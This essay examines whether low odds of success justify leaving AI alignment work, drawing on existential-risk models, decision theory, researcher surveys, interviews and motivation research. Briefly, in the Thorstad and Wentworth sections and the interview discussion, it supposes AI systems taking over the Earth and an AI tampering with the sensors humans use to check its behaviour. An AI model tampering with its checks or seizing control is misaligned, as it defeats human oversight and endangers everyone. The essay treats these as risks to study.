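If existential risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of surviving it from 80% to 82%. Surviving secures this century and, on average, 999 more. If each century is worth v, the gain is 2% of 1,000v, or 20v. If the risk stays at 20% in every century, the same cut gains 0.1v.

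If the perilous period lasts N centuries and the risk afterwards is s, the gain becomes

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term is the extra value expected during the perilous period, and is never more than v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. The table shows the gain from a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk during the perilous period is 20% per century.

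| Length of the perilous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who has the same chance on each day of this year. If both can expect long and happy lives afterwards, the first should spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

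The length of the perilous period also determines whether a higher risk makes the work more or less valuable. For a fixed f, the second term is largest when r = 1/N. If the danger ends with this century, a higher risk always makes the work more valuable. If it lasts ten centuries, raising the risk above 10% per century makes the work less valuable, because humanity is then unlikely to survive the other nine.

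Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk a thousandfold. He takes international unity as an example. If all countries united into one actor, it would have only twenty times as many people to look after as a country with 5% of the world's population, and less than seven times as many as India or China, which each have more than 15%.

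Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies grow richer, additional consumption is worth less to them and survival is worth more, so they should move resources into safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this economic argument among the best, but objects that in Aschenbrenner's model the risk comes from consumption, while pessimists mostly fear technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. The argument also assumes that societies allocate resources optimally, which pessimists say they don't.

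Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for total existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine that had already taken over the Earth.

Thorstad's verdict on the hypothesis softened between versions. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) called it "probably false", while the later *High risk, low reward* calls the arguments for it inconclusive. Both papers concentrate on arguments that don't depend on AI. In the later one, he sets aside the possibility that AI ends the perilous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the remaining risks.

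Alignment researchers need to know how dangerous later centuries would be if alignment succeeded. Humanity would then have very capable systems that do what people intend. Such systems might prevent engineered pandemics and detect hostile AI, but they would have to keep doing so for thousands of centuries, and nobody has evidence about whether they could.

### How much credence is enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that the time of perils hypothesis doesn't have to be probable. A 1% credence in very high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, so showing that the arguments for the hypothesis are inconclusive settles little. In the earlier example, a researcher who sees a 1% chance that later risk falls to 0.1% per century, and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%, should value the cut at about 0.3v instead of 0.1v. If the 1% chance is of later risk falling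 to one in a million per century, the cut is worth 200v.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar calculation in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. He assumes, for the sake of argument, a 10% chance that humanity can reach a state with almost no risk and a 10% chance that nothing else destroys it first. Together these divide the value of preventing a catastrophe by 100, which hardly matters if the starting figure is 10^52 lives. To cancel the large stakes, the probability of a vast future would have to fall at least as fast as its size increases, and he sees no reason to be confident that it does.

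Thorstad answered in December 2025, in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, that people can always name more hypotheses with enormous stakes. His example is a dictator called Carol who tortures everybody for a very long time. He thinks nobody should give that a 1% probability, and that a claim about the distant future has a negligible probability until somebody argues for it. The version of the time of perils hypothesis that supports the largest values combines several such claims, namely that risk is high now, will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million or a billion years. He adds that if defenders answer every objection by accepting a small probability, those probabilities will eventually offset even very large stakes.

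Chappell replied in the comments that he had been explaining how expected value works and that his percentages were illustrative. He also said that a dystopia under Carol is far less credible than a time of perils. A commenter said the real dispute must be about whether the hypothesis deserves a very low credence, and that he would probably side with Chappell if "very low" meant less than about one in 10,000.

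I don't expect any researcher to hold a precise credence about later risk, but she doesn't need one to see that it is a mistake to average the possible risks before calculating the value of survival. If she gives equal credence to later risks of 20% and 0.1% per century, surviving this century is worth about 500v on average. The average risk of about 10% would suggest only 10v. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thought it overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. If he is right, Bostrom's figure falls by perhaps a few orders of magnitude. Thorstad's case requires confidence that a long future is extremely unlikely, and his objections to particular arguments for safety don't by themselves justify that confidence.

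### Pessimism about the danger and about the remedy

Thorstad's pessimist thinks r, the danger, is high, while a researcher who gives up usually believes that f, the fraction of the danger that her work removes, is close to zero. Neither belief implies the other, since someone could think AI carries a 5% risk that nobody knows how to reduce, or a 90% risk that a year of competent engineering would halve.

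In every version of the model, a researcher's work is worth f times r times the value of surviving the century. When r is high in every century, the value of surviving is low, which is why r cancels in the simple model. Nothing offsets a low f, so a researcher who divides her estimate of f by a thousand should also divide the value of her work by a thousand, however long the future may be. Her work can still be worth doing if the stakes are large enough.

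Thorstad varies r, the existential risk per century, but holds fixed f, the fraction of this century's risk that the work removes. On the logistic curve, f is proportional to the chance of success, as tractability is. If AI is the only risk this century, raising the estimated danger from 90% to 99% therefore cuts f to a tenth. If every century carries the same risk, the work is worth f times v, the value of one century, so its value keeps falling as the odds worsen. If the danger ends with this century, the work is still most valuable when the chance of success is 50%.

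Learning that the danger is greater reduces the value of a researcher's work if she is already near the bottom of the curve, even under the time of perils hypothesis. She may still stay in the field because, under that hypothesis, the remaining value is multiplied by a very large number.

### Whether to ignore tiny probabilities

Some philosophers reject this kind of multiplication when the probability is small enough. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton begins with two puzzles. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, so a player who maximises expected value would pay any finite price to play, although she will probably win very little. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises someone a fantastic reward in return for her wallet. However little she believes him, he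 can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

Monton concludes that in some situations, someone who maximises expected utility is very likely to end up needlessly poor and close to death. He recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake.

Hayden Wilkinson has defended choosing a tiny chance of an enormous prize over a modest prize that is certain. His argument starts from trades that look reasonable, in which one accepts a slightly lower chance of winning for a much larger prize. If each trade in a long series is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive, then the last gamble is better than the sure thing at the start, even though the gamble will almost certainly yield nothing.

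*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, illustrates such a series with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. She can trade it for a ticket that gives ten times as many years but works with probability 0.999, and then keep making similar trades. After 50,000 trades, she has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working. She will almost certainly die that night, even though each trade looked good.

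Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value such prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

- A reckless theory recommends risking arbitrarily great gains at arbitrarily long odds for the sake of something enormous.
- A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily great gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk.
- A non-transitive theory denies that A must be better than C when A is better than B and B is better than C.

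Maximising expected value is reckless if there is no upper limit to how good an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas also examine a tidied-up version of the discounting that Monton favours. If a person ignores every probability below some threshold, and a small change would push a chance of saving humanity just under it, no prize could compensate her for that change. Tomi Francis's summary of the paper gives everyday examples of recklessness and of the opposite fault, timidity. It would be timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shop, and reckless to borrow from a violent loan shark to pay for a party in case you win the lottery tomorrow.

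A researcher can't dismiss Bostrom's argument just by calling its conclusion fanatical, because the trilemma shows that the alternatives also have conclusions that are hard to accept. The trilemma doesn't show which feature people should accept.

### How small is one researcher's contribution?

Discounting small probabilities would give a researcher a reason to leave only if her chance of making a difference falls below the threshold. *Epistemics (Part 10)* lists some proposed thresholds. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested ignoring probabilities around one in 100,000, and Émile Borel one in a million, while Monton's threshold is 5 × 10^−16, or one in two quadrillion.

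The estimates in the previous section put one career's contribution at about 10 to 49 in a million, which is at or above Condorcet's threshold. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, suggested that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, that money pays for 5,000 researcher-years, and a 40-year career contributes a much lower figure of about one in 12 million. This is below Condorcet's and Borel's thresholds but 160 million times Monton's.

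The two higher thresholds are hard to follow in everyday life. Greaves and MacAskill point out that driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt. Someone who applied Condorcet's rule to each journey separately would never wear one.

Thorstad objects that the probability of the whole story matters, including the claims about the distant future. If the researcher thinks humanity has only a 1% chance of reaching safety after surviving AI, her estimate falls from one in 12 million to about one in 1.2 billion, which is still more than a million times Monton's threshold. His rule would apply to her only if she had much stronger doubts, or several more to multiply together, as a researcher who thinks success nearly impossible might.

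Whether a possibility counts as remote also depends on how it is defined. In the first section's example, the field has a 5.000% chance of success without the researcher and a 5.001% chance with her. If she considers only whether humanity survives, neither probability is tiny. If she treats humanity surviving because of her as a separate possibility, its probability is one in 100,000. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects to ignoring remote possibilities partly because the results depend on how a person divides up the possibilities.

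Ignoring small probabilities matters most when many people do it. If 10,000 researchers each add a one in a million chance of preventing the catastrophe, and each ignores her own contribution, together they abandon a 1% chance. None of them would call that chance negligible if she could provide all of it herself. The dispute about tiny probabilities therefore gives an ordinary researcher little reason to leave, though it does weaken an argument that rests on a one in a trillion chance of saving 10^52 lives.

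### Giving future people less weight

A researcher may accept every probability so far and still reject Bostrom's view that a life counts the same whenever it is lived. Discounting all future lives by the same factor makes little difference. If she counts each future life as a millionth of a present one, Bostrom's 10^16 lives still count as much as ten billion present lives.

Discounting future lives by a fixed percentage each year has a much larger effect. At 1% a year, a life lived a thousand years from now counts for about one 23,000th of a life today, and an endless future counts for about as much as the next hundred years would without discounting. Economists commonly discount climate damage by several per cent a year. They usually justify this partly by uncertainty about whether anybody will be there to benefit, and *High risk, low reward* points out that a high existential risk already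 creates that uncertainty. A risk of 20% per century has the same effect as a discount rate of about 0.2% a year. Defending higher rates may require pure time preference, the view that later benefits matter less simply because they are later, which many philosophers find hard to justify.

The table uses the earlier example of the researcher who could save 1,000 lives in another career. When the field's chance of success is 1%, she adds one in a million to that chance, and her contribution falls in proportion as the field's chance falls. The figures again assume ten billion lives per century, except in Bostrom's estimate.

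| What she counts | Lives at stake | Smallest contribution worth staying for | Chance of success at which she should leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's billion-year future | 10^16 | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in a billion |
| A future with 0.1% risk per century after this one | 10 trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a million |
| A future with 20% risk per century after this one | 50 billion | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 5,000 |
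| All future lives, discounted at 1% a year | 10 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Only people alive now | 8 billion | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 800 |

An estimate of the odds can change the decision for someone who counts only people alive now. A career that adds 10 to 49 in a million to the chance of success saves roughly 80,000 to 390,000 of them in expectation, so she should stay. At the rate implied by Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, it saves about 640, and she should take the other job. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be cost-effective enough to be justified by its benefits to people alive now.

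The same contribution is also worth more to this researcher if the catastrophe is ten years away than if it is sixty years away. In sixty years, many of the people she hopes to protect will have died of other causes, and the rest will have fewer years left to lose.

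## Surveys, interviews and headcounts of researchers

Under the models in the last two sections, leaving makes sense only when the chance of success is very low, or when a researcher's own contribution is tiny for some other reason. Surveys show how many researchers hold views that extreme, and give some clues about whether difficulty puts people off. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked the most relevant questions of the most people. Since 2016 it has run four surveys of researchers who published at leading machine-learning venues.

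### Important and hard, but not more valuable

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), report the third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. Before the questions on alignment, respondents read a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces as an argument for why highly advanced AI might pose a risk. Russell's worry is that a very capable system may pursue a goal that doesn't quite match what people value. AI Impacts then asked:

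- whether the argument points at an important problem
- how valuable it is to work on this problem today, compared with other problems in AI
- how hard the problem is, compared with other problems in AI

Of the respondents, 41% called the problem very important and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. Some 36% thought it was harder than other problems in AI, and 21% thought it was much harder. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

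We would expect that combination if difficulty discourages people. Someone who thinks alignment is twice as important as a typical AI problem but half as tractable should rate work on the two as equally valuable. A reader of the blog thezvi suggested that the respondents may think alignment is intractable, either for now or by its nature. In the discussion of *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, someone quoted Hamming's view that a problem is important only if "you have a reasonable attack".

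Many respondents may instead have thought it too early to start, since the question asks about work "today" and their combined forecast in 2023 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. If so, their ratings of the work's value should rise as the expected date approaches, whereas people who think the problem intractable have no such reason to change their minds. Some may also doubt that the work would do any good even if it went well. According to another comment on the same survey, more safety work would be bad if it failed to improve safety and instead helped lobbyists to pass terrible policies. Or the respondents may not have thought hard about their answers. A second reader of thezvi suspected that most spent less than 30 seconds on any question and were mainly expressing which camp they belonged to.

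The totals also don't show whether the same people gave all these answers. If everyone answered all three questions, 54% called the problem at least very important and 57% called it harder than other problems, so as few as 11% may have said both.

The bigger difficulty is that researchers can think alignment is harder than other problems in AI and still expect it to be solved. In the same survey, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 5%, which leaves a 95% chance of avoiding such an outcome. A researcher with this view can keep working on computer vision because she expects others to solve alignment.

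In both 2022 and 2023, about a third of respondents wanted society to prioritise AI safety research much more than it did, more than twice the share in 2016. Safety research is a broader category than the problem in Russell's passage, but the answers suggest that many researchers who weren't doing safety research themselves wanted others to do more of it.

### How pessimistic are they?

AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It emailed 19,874 invitations to people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues, according to a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% replied, and AI Impacts kept 1,580 responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

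The table gives the year by which respondents thought there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of such machines by | Median chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

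According to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the first two medians come from a question about whether the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The last two come from a question about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the wording of that question.

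The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group changes its answer. In 2024, 51% of respondents across three versions of the question gave at least 10%, so the median would have been below 10% if a few of them had said 5%. AI Impacts also draws a new sample each time, so the figures don't show that any individual became more pessimistic.

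Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the 2023 survey's question about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that everyone who completed that survey answered questions about such outcomes in two different ways, and that the medians for four precise wordings were all 5% except for one of 10%. One odd phrase is therefore unlikely to have produced the result. This doesn't address the bias that could come from missing the nine in ten who ignored the invitation to the fourth survey, or from including too few researchers at leading AI companies, whom Portfolio describes as probably underrepresented because their employers publish less than they used to.

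Even taken at face value, these estimates are far from hopeless. On the logistic curve, a researcher who raises her estimate of the danger from 5% to 10% should value work on it almost twice as much. Most of the 26% of respondents in 2024 who put the danger at 25% or more have stronger reasons than their colleagues to work on the problem, as long as they agree about how far a unit of effort moves the odds. A low chance of success can't be a good reason for most machine-learning researchers to stay out of alignment, though they may have other good reasons.

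### People who already work on the risk

People who have chosen to work on these risks are more pessimistic. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports a survey of 44 people working on AI risk. One commenter had predicted much lower figures and ranked the results about fourth highest among roughly 15 earlier estimates. As he had expected, staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave much higher estimates than the other respondents.

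In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit for leaders in existential risk work estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and agreed to make their estimates public. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Nine people put the chance at 70% or more, and the highest estimate was 95%.

For comparison, the invented researcher in the previous section who counted only people alive now had reason to leave when the odds of success fell to about one in 800, though someone with less to offer should leave sooner. If these answers are typical of the field's leaders, very few of them are pessimistic enough for the logistic model to imply that a productive researcher should give up. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, extra effort in that model has three quarters of its maximum effect.

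The organisers also asked respondents to choose up to three fields of work that should get more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14. Advocacy, policy and corporate campaigning came near the top. This could mean the field's leaders have lost faith in technical work and want to switch approach. It could also mean they think technical work already has most of the people it needs, since the question was about additional resources.

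People who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give slightly higher estimates of the risk (a correlation of −0.25 between the expected date and the estimate). The group that expected it by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI, while the group that expected it later leaned towards spending less. If bad news generally made people give up on alignment, we might expect the opposite. However, a near date may make the work seem more urgent as well as less likely to succeed, and anyone who had already given up because of the bad news would not have been at the summit.

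High estimates of the risk seem at least compatible with an interest in the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience at a Harvard event. Their mean estimate beforehand was 50.5%, about three times that of the machine-learning researchers in 2023. But attending a talk is a much smaller commitment than a career in the field. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, so some of the audience may have been estimating the danger if nobody acts to reduce it, rather than the chance that the field will fail.

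### What they say in interviews

Few interviewers have asked researchers why they stay in the field or leave it. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer chose people based on their seniority, the range of their opinions and backgrounds, and how easily he could reach them. He asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe, which research direction would reduce the risk most, and what mistakes the community had made.

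In one question, the experts imagined that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe and explained how. Their answers centred on technical solutions, a culture of safety among AI researchers, sensible regulation and a more fundamental science of AI. Because the question assumes success, someone who considers success nearly impossible could give the same answer as an optimist. The answers therefore show what people would attempt, but give little evidence of whether the odds affect their decision to attempt it.

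Seven of the 17 interviewees accepted to some degree the standard story in which a misaligned AI system takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. Others feared instability, extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions. Researchers who call the work hopeless could therefore mean different things. David Krueger, one of the interviewees, saw humanity's failure to coordinate as the underlying problem and compared it to the decades of inaction on climate change. Someone with that view may think alignment research has poor prospects for reasons other than the difficulty of the technical problem.

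A few interviewees objected to the whole project because they thought people in AI safety already spend too much time on theories of how their work will have an impact. If that attitude is common, many researchers don't calculate their chance of making a difference, and a change in the odds might not affect them much.

SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which the nonprofit Palisade Research published in 2026. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Asked why people stay at such companies, he said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk.

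Nanda's test is based on his marginal contribution rather than the chance of success, which is close to what the formal models recommend. By that test, he could stay if the risk were 90% and leave if it were 1%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. In the logistic model, a researcher has the most reason to stay at those odds.

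Stated reasons like Nanda's deserve some caution, because anyone with a well-paid and interesting job has an incentive to believe the work helps. Mary Phuong, also at Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and a large share of them worked on safety teams. At the time of SMARTmania's report, Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and released 12.

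Other safety researchers have said publicly that they keep working despite high estimates of the risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. He and Nanda show that researchers can take the danger seriously and stay, but neither has said that success is very unlikely.

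### Moving to easier problems

Low odds of success may change what researchers work on long before they drive anyone out of the field. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that most of the field has settled on problems where progress is easy and neglects those that might decide whether humanity survives. He compares these researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, where he can see.

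Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves into technical governance. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other. He produces small but tangible results, feels he is making progress, and keeps his funding. Wentworth thinks Bob hasn't helped with any of the likely bottlenecks, but funders can see Bob's output more easily than they can judge whether it matters.

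This process could change the makeup of a field without changing anybody's mind. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year half of those left in the first group give up, and a tenth of those left in the second. After three years, about six people still work on the hard problems and 36 on the easy ones, so about 85% of the remaining researchers work on easy problems. Some of those who gave up may still work elsewhere in AI safety, as Alice does, but they are no longer counted among the people working on hard alignment problems.

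Wentworth adds a second, psychological explanation. Another newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people rely on to check its behaviour. She briefly wonders how to solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and turns back to something easier. She finds a justification only afterwards, perhaps that the simpler version will still be useful, or that future AI systems will solve the rest. Carol may never form an opinion about her chance of success. She turns away because she sees no starting point, and no survey question about p(doom) would reveal that.

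Employers may also select for optimism. Wentworth describes a hypothetical company head who wants to win the race to build advanced AI and needs a safety strategy. He consults one thinker who says alignment is incompatible with racing and another whose views might permit racing, and he adopts the second thinker's views. If companies behave like this, researchers who think alignment is very hard will find fewer jobs that let them act on that belief, and some will leave the field because they can't find an employer.

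Wentworth makes concessions that a defender of the easier work could use. He assumes that the field is searching in the wrong place and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He also accepts that under his selection model the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. His examples of Alice and Bob are invented, and he does not count how many researchers have made either choice.

Two of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* argued that researchers should concentrate on the possibility that human-level AI will resemble current language models, however likely that is, because they can study language models now but can't study a system that nobody has invented. They compared this to a pedestrian who should pay attention to the truck coming towards him, even though heart disease is statistically the greater danger. Hamming's remark about teleportation also supports them. If nobody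 has a way to attack the hardest problem, a researcher who leaves it alone may be using her time sensibly.

Wentworth's second explanation is hard to test by asking people. He predicts that a researcher who is avoiding a hard problem will always have a justification, and will find another if someone refutes the first. But a researcher who chose an easier problem for good reasons can also justify the choice. To tell the two apart, we would have to know whether the easier work eventually helps with the harder problem, for instance by producing tools for it.

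He does think some people can make progress on the hard problems. In his experience, physicists tend to see ways forward where others see none, and he thinks the work requires roughly the skill of a physics postdoc. He blames the shortage of such people on recruitment through effective altruism clubs at universities, which mostly attract undergraduates. If he is right, whether someone believes a problem is hopeless depends partly on their own ability. Alice would be right to leave a problem that someone with more training should keep working on, because the two differ in personal fit, not in their view of the field's odds.

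### Counting people

If the field has grown while its warnings have become more alarming, that would be evidence against the idea that pessimism drives researchers away, but the available headcounts are poor. The older 80,000 Hours estimate of around 300 people was so uncertain that a later count of 1,000 would look like rapid growth and still fall inside its 90% interval. Estimates also depend on whether they include policy staff, journalists and people at AI companies who spend part of their time on safety.

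Even perfectly accurate headcounts would show only the net effect of arrivals and departures. Suppose a field has 300 members, of whom 100 are pessimists. In one year, 30% of the pessimists and 10% of the others leave, and 150 new people join. The field loses 50 people but still grows to 400. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that pessimism does no harm, because they wouldn't see that pessimists left at three times the rate of the others.

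Growth of this kind would show that a pessimistic field need not shrink, but not that pessimists stay in it. Members' average estimate of the danger could rise even as the most pessimistic left, because those who stayed might become more worried and new recruits might arrive already alarmed.

Funding, pay and publicity can draw people into a field whatever its odds of success. A well-funded field can offer more positions, and a machine-learning graduate may take a safety job at an AI company because it is a good job. Alarming estimates can also attract people through publicity. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about extinction, the Los Angeles Times reported that the debate had reached many people outside the field. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano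 as seeing a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. Some readers of such warnings may decide that the problem needs them and others that it is too late to bother, but a headcount would include only the first group.

Retention figures from training programmes are more useful in principle, because they follow a known group of people over time, but they depend on what each programme counts as staying. Wentworth imagines Alice and Bob starting out in programmes such as MATS and AI Safety Camp, which train newcomers to the field. Alice gives up on her original problem because she can make no progress, then switches to a different approach but keeps working on the risk. A programme that counts everyone still working in AI safety would record both as successes, while one that counts only alignment research would record Alice as a loss. Neither figure would show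 how likely she thought success was when she made her choice.

### The people who aren't there

Surveys of AI safety workers include only people who joined the field and stayed. If people who think their work is useless tend to leave, surveys of those who remain will show little sign that low odds discourage anyone. Among the 59 respondents before the 2026 summit, those with the highest estimates of risk may be less discouraged by them than most people would be.

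The interviews have similar gaps. Everyone interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* at least partly accepted that AI is an existential risk, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff hold some of the bleakest views, was available to take part. Palisade did include former employees of AI companies. One of them, Jeffrey Ladish, said he left Anthropic because AI development needs real government oversight, which is a reason to change approach rather than give up.

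The AI Impacts surveys and Vael Gates's *AI Risk Discussions*, a series of interviews with AI researchers, both include large numbers of researchers who never went into safety. The three alignment questions are closely related to this topic, but respondents compare alignment with other problems in AI rather than explain their own careers. A respondent could rate alignment as hard and no more valuable than other work because she thinks it is hopeless, because she expects others to solve it, or because she enjoys what she already does.

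A useful survey would ask applicants to training programmes and jobs to estimate the field's chance of success and how much their own work would add. Researchers could then contact all of them several years later, including those who had turned down an offer or left, and compare the people who stayed with those who didn't. Both estimates matter because Nanda's answer suggests that some people would leave over the second and pay little attention to the first.

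## Experiments on low odds and effort

Experimenters can test whether low odds make people try less by giving people different odds at random and measuring how hard they work. Surveys of researchers can't show this, because those with bleak views may differ from their colleagues in many other ways. Psychologists have run such experiments, or something close to them, with games, charity appeals and messages about climate change. Low odds sometimes reduce effort in these experiments, but less reliably than we might expect, and there is often another explanation for the drop.

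### Atkinson's curve

Atkinson (1957), in *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior*, calculated the pull of a task from how strongly a person wants to achieve things in general (M), her own estimate of her chance of succeeding at the task (P), and the pride she would take in succeeding. He assumed that people take more pride in harder tasks, and set the pride at 1 − P:

pull = M × P × (1 − P)

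The formula multiplies the chance of success by the chance of failure. If M is 1, the pull is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50%, 0.09 when it is 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 when it is 1%.

People also want to avoid failing. Failing at something easy is humiliating, while few people mind failing at something nearly impossible, so in Atkinson's model the fear of failure is strongest at even odds too. Someone who can't get out of a task should try hardest when the odds are even, whichever motive is stronger in her, because she can avoid failure only by succeeding. When people can choose their task, those who mainly want to achieve should pick even odds, and those who mainly fear failure should pick something very easy or something almost hopeless, where failure would be "no cause for self-blame and embarrassment". On this account, a researcher who hates failing might be drawn to a problem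 with a 1% chance of success, because nobody would blame her for not solving it.

To test the model, Atkinson offered female college students a small cash prize for doing well at two 20-minute tasks. He varied the odds by telling them how many people they were competing against and how many prizes there were. Students did better at intermediate odds than at very long or very short ones, whether they scored high or low on a measure of achievement motivation. David McClelland watched five-year-olds play a ring-toss game and found that those with a strong motive to achieve tended to throw from a modest distance. The others more often stood right over the peg or so far away that they had almost no chance.

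The evidence for the exact curve is weaker. The most motivated students performed best when the stated odds were about one in three, so Atkinson had to add the assumption that people who are keen to achieve overestimate their chances. Lecture slides from the Personality Project report that later ring-toss studies also found a hump that didn't peak at even odds. The evidence that the odds affect performance is weaker still. A later experiment varied the odds of winning a cash prize and found no effect on how well people did. Their commitment to winning was the best predictor of their performance. Other attempts to repeat Atkinson's result have also failed.

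The Personality Project slides also summarise a small experiment by Feather on whether people persist after failing. Among people whose desire to achieve was stronger than their fear of failure, six of eight persisted at a task with a stated 70% chance of success, but only two of nine persisted at one with a stated 5% chance. Among those whose fear was stronger, three of nine persisted at the 70% task and six of eight at the 5% task.

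Atkinson's model predicts this pattern. When ambitious people fail at a task they thought was easy, their estimate of the odds falls towards 50% and the task becomes more attractive to them, but it becomes less attractive if they already thought it was hard. For fearful people, each failure at a nearly hopeless task makes the next failure less embarrassing. An experiment on 34 people is weak evidence, but if the pattern is real, ambitious researchers would leave a field with low odds before anxious ones did.

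The assumption about pride fits existential risk badly. A researcher who wants humanity to survive presumably doesn't want it less if survival turns out to be easy. If she values success equally at all odds, her motivation is proportional to P, so it falls steadily as the odds worsen instead of peaking at even odds.

### A strong threat and a weak remedy

An efficacy belief is a person's belief that an action works, or that she or her group can carry it out. She can be confident of one and doubt the other. A researcher may be sure that solving alignment would prevent a catastrophe but doubt that anyone can do it in time. Or she may find policy papers easy to write but think no government will act on them.

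Psychologists who study health campaigns have built several theories around these beliefs. One of the most widely used is Witte's extended parallel process model, which *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* summarises. In this model, a person who sees a frightening message judges how bad the danger is and how likely it is to affect her. She also judges whether the recommended action works and whether she can carry it out. If she is confident of both, she tries to control the danger by following the advice; otherwise, she tries to control her fear by rejecting the message. For example, a smoker who thinks he can't quit may decide that doctors exaggerate the danger.

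In this model, someone who stops believing the remedy will work may also come to doubt the danger. A researcher who left alignment because she thought it was unlikely to succeed might later say the risk was never very high, and a survey would count her as an optimist.

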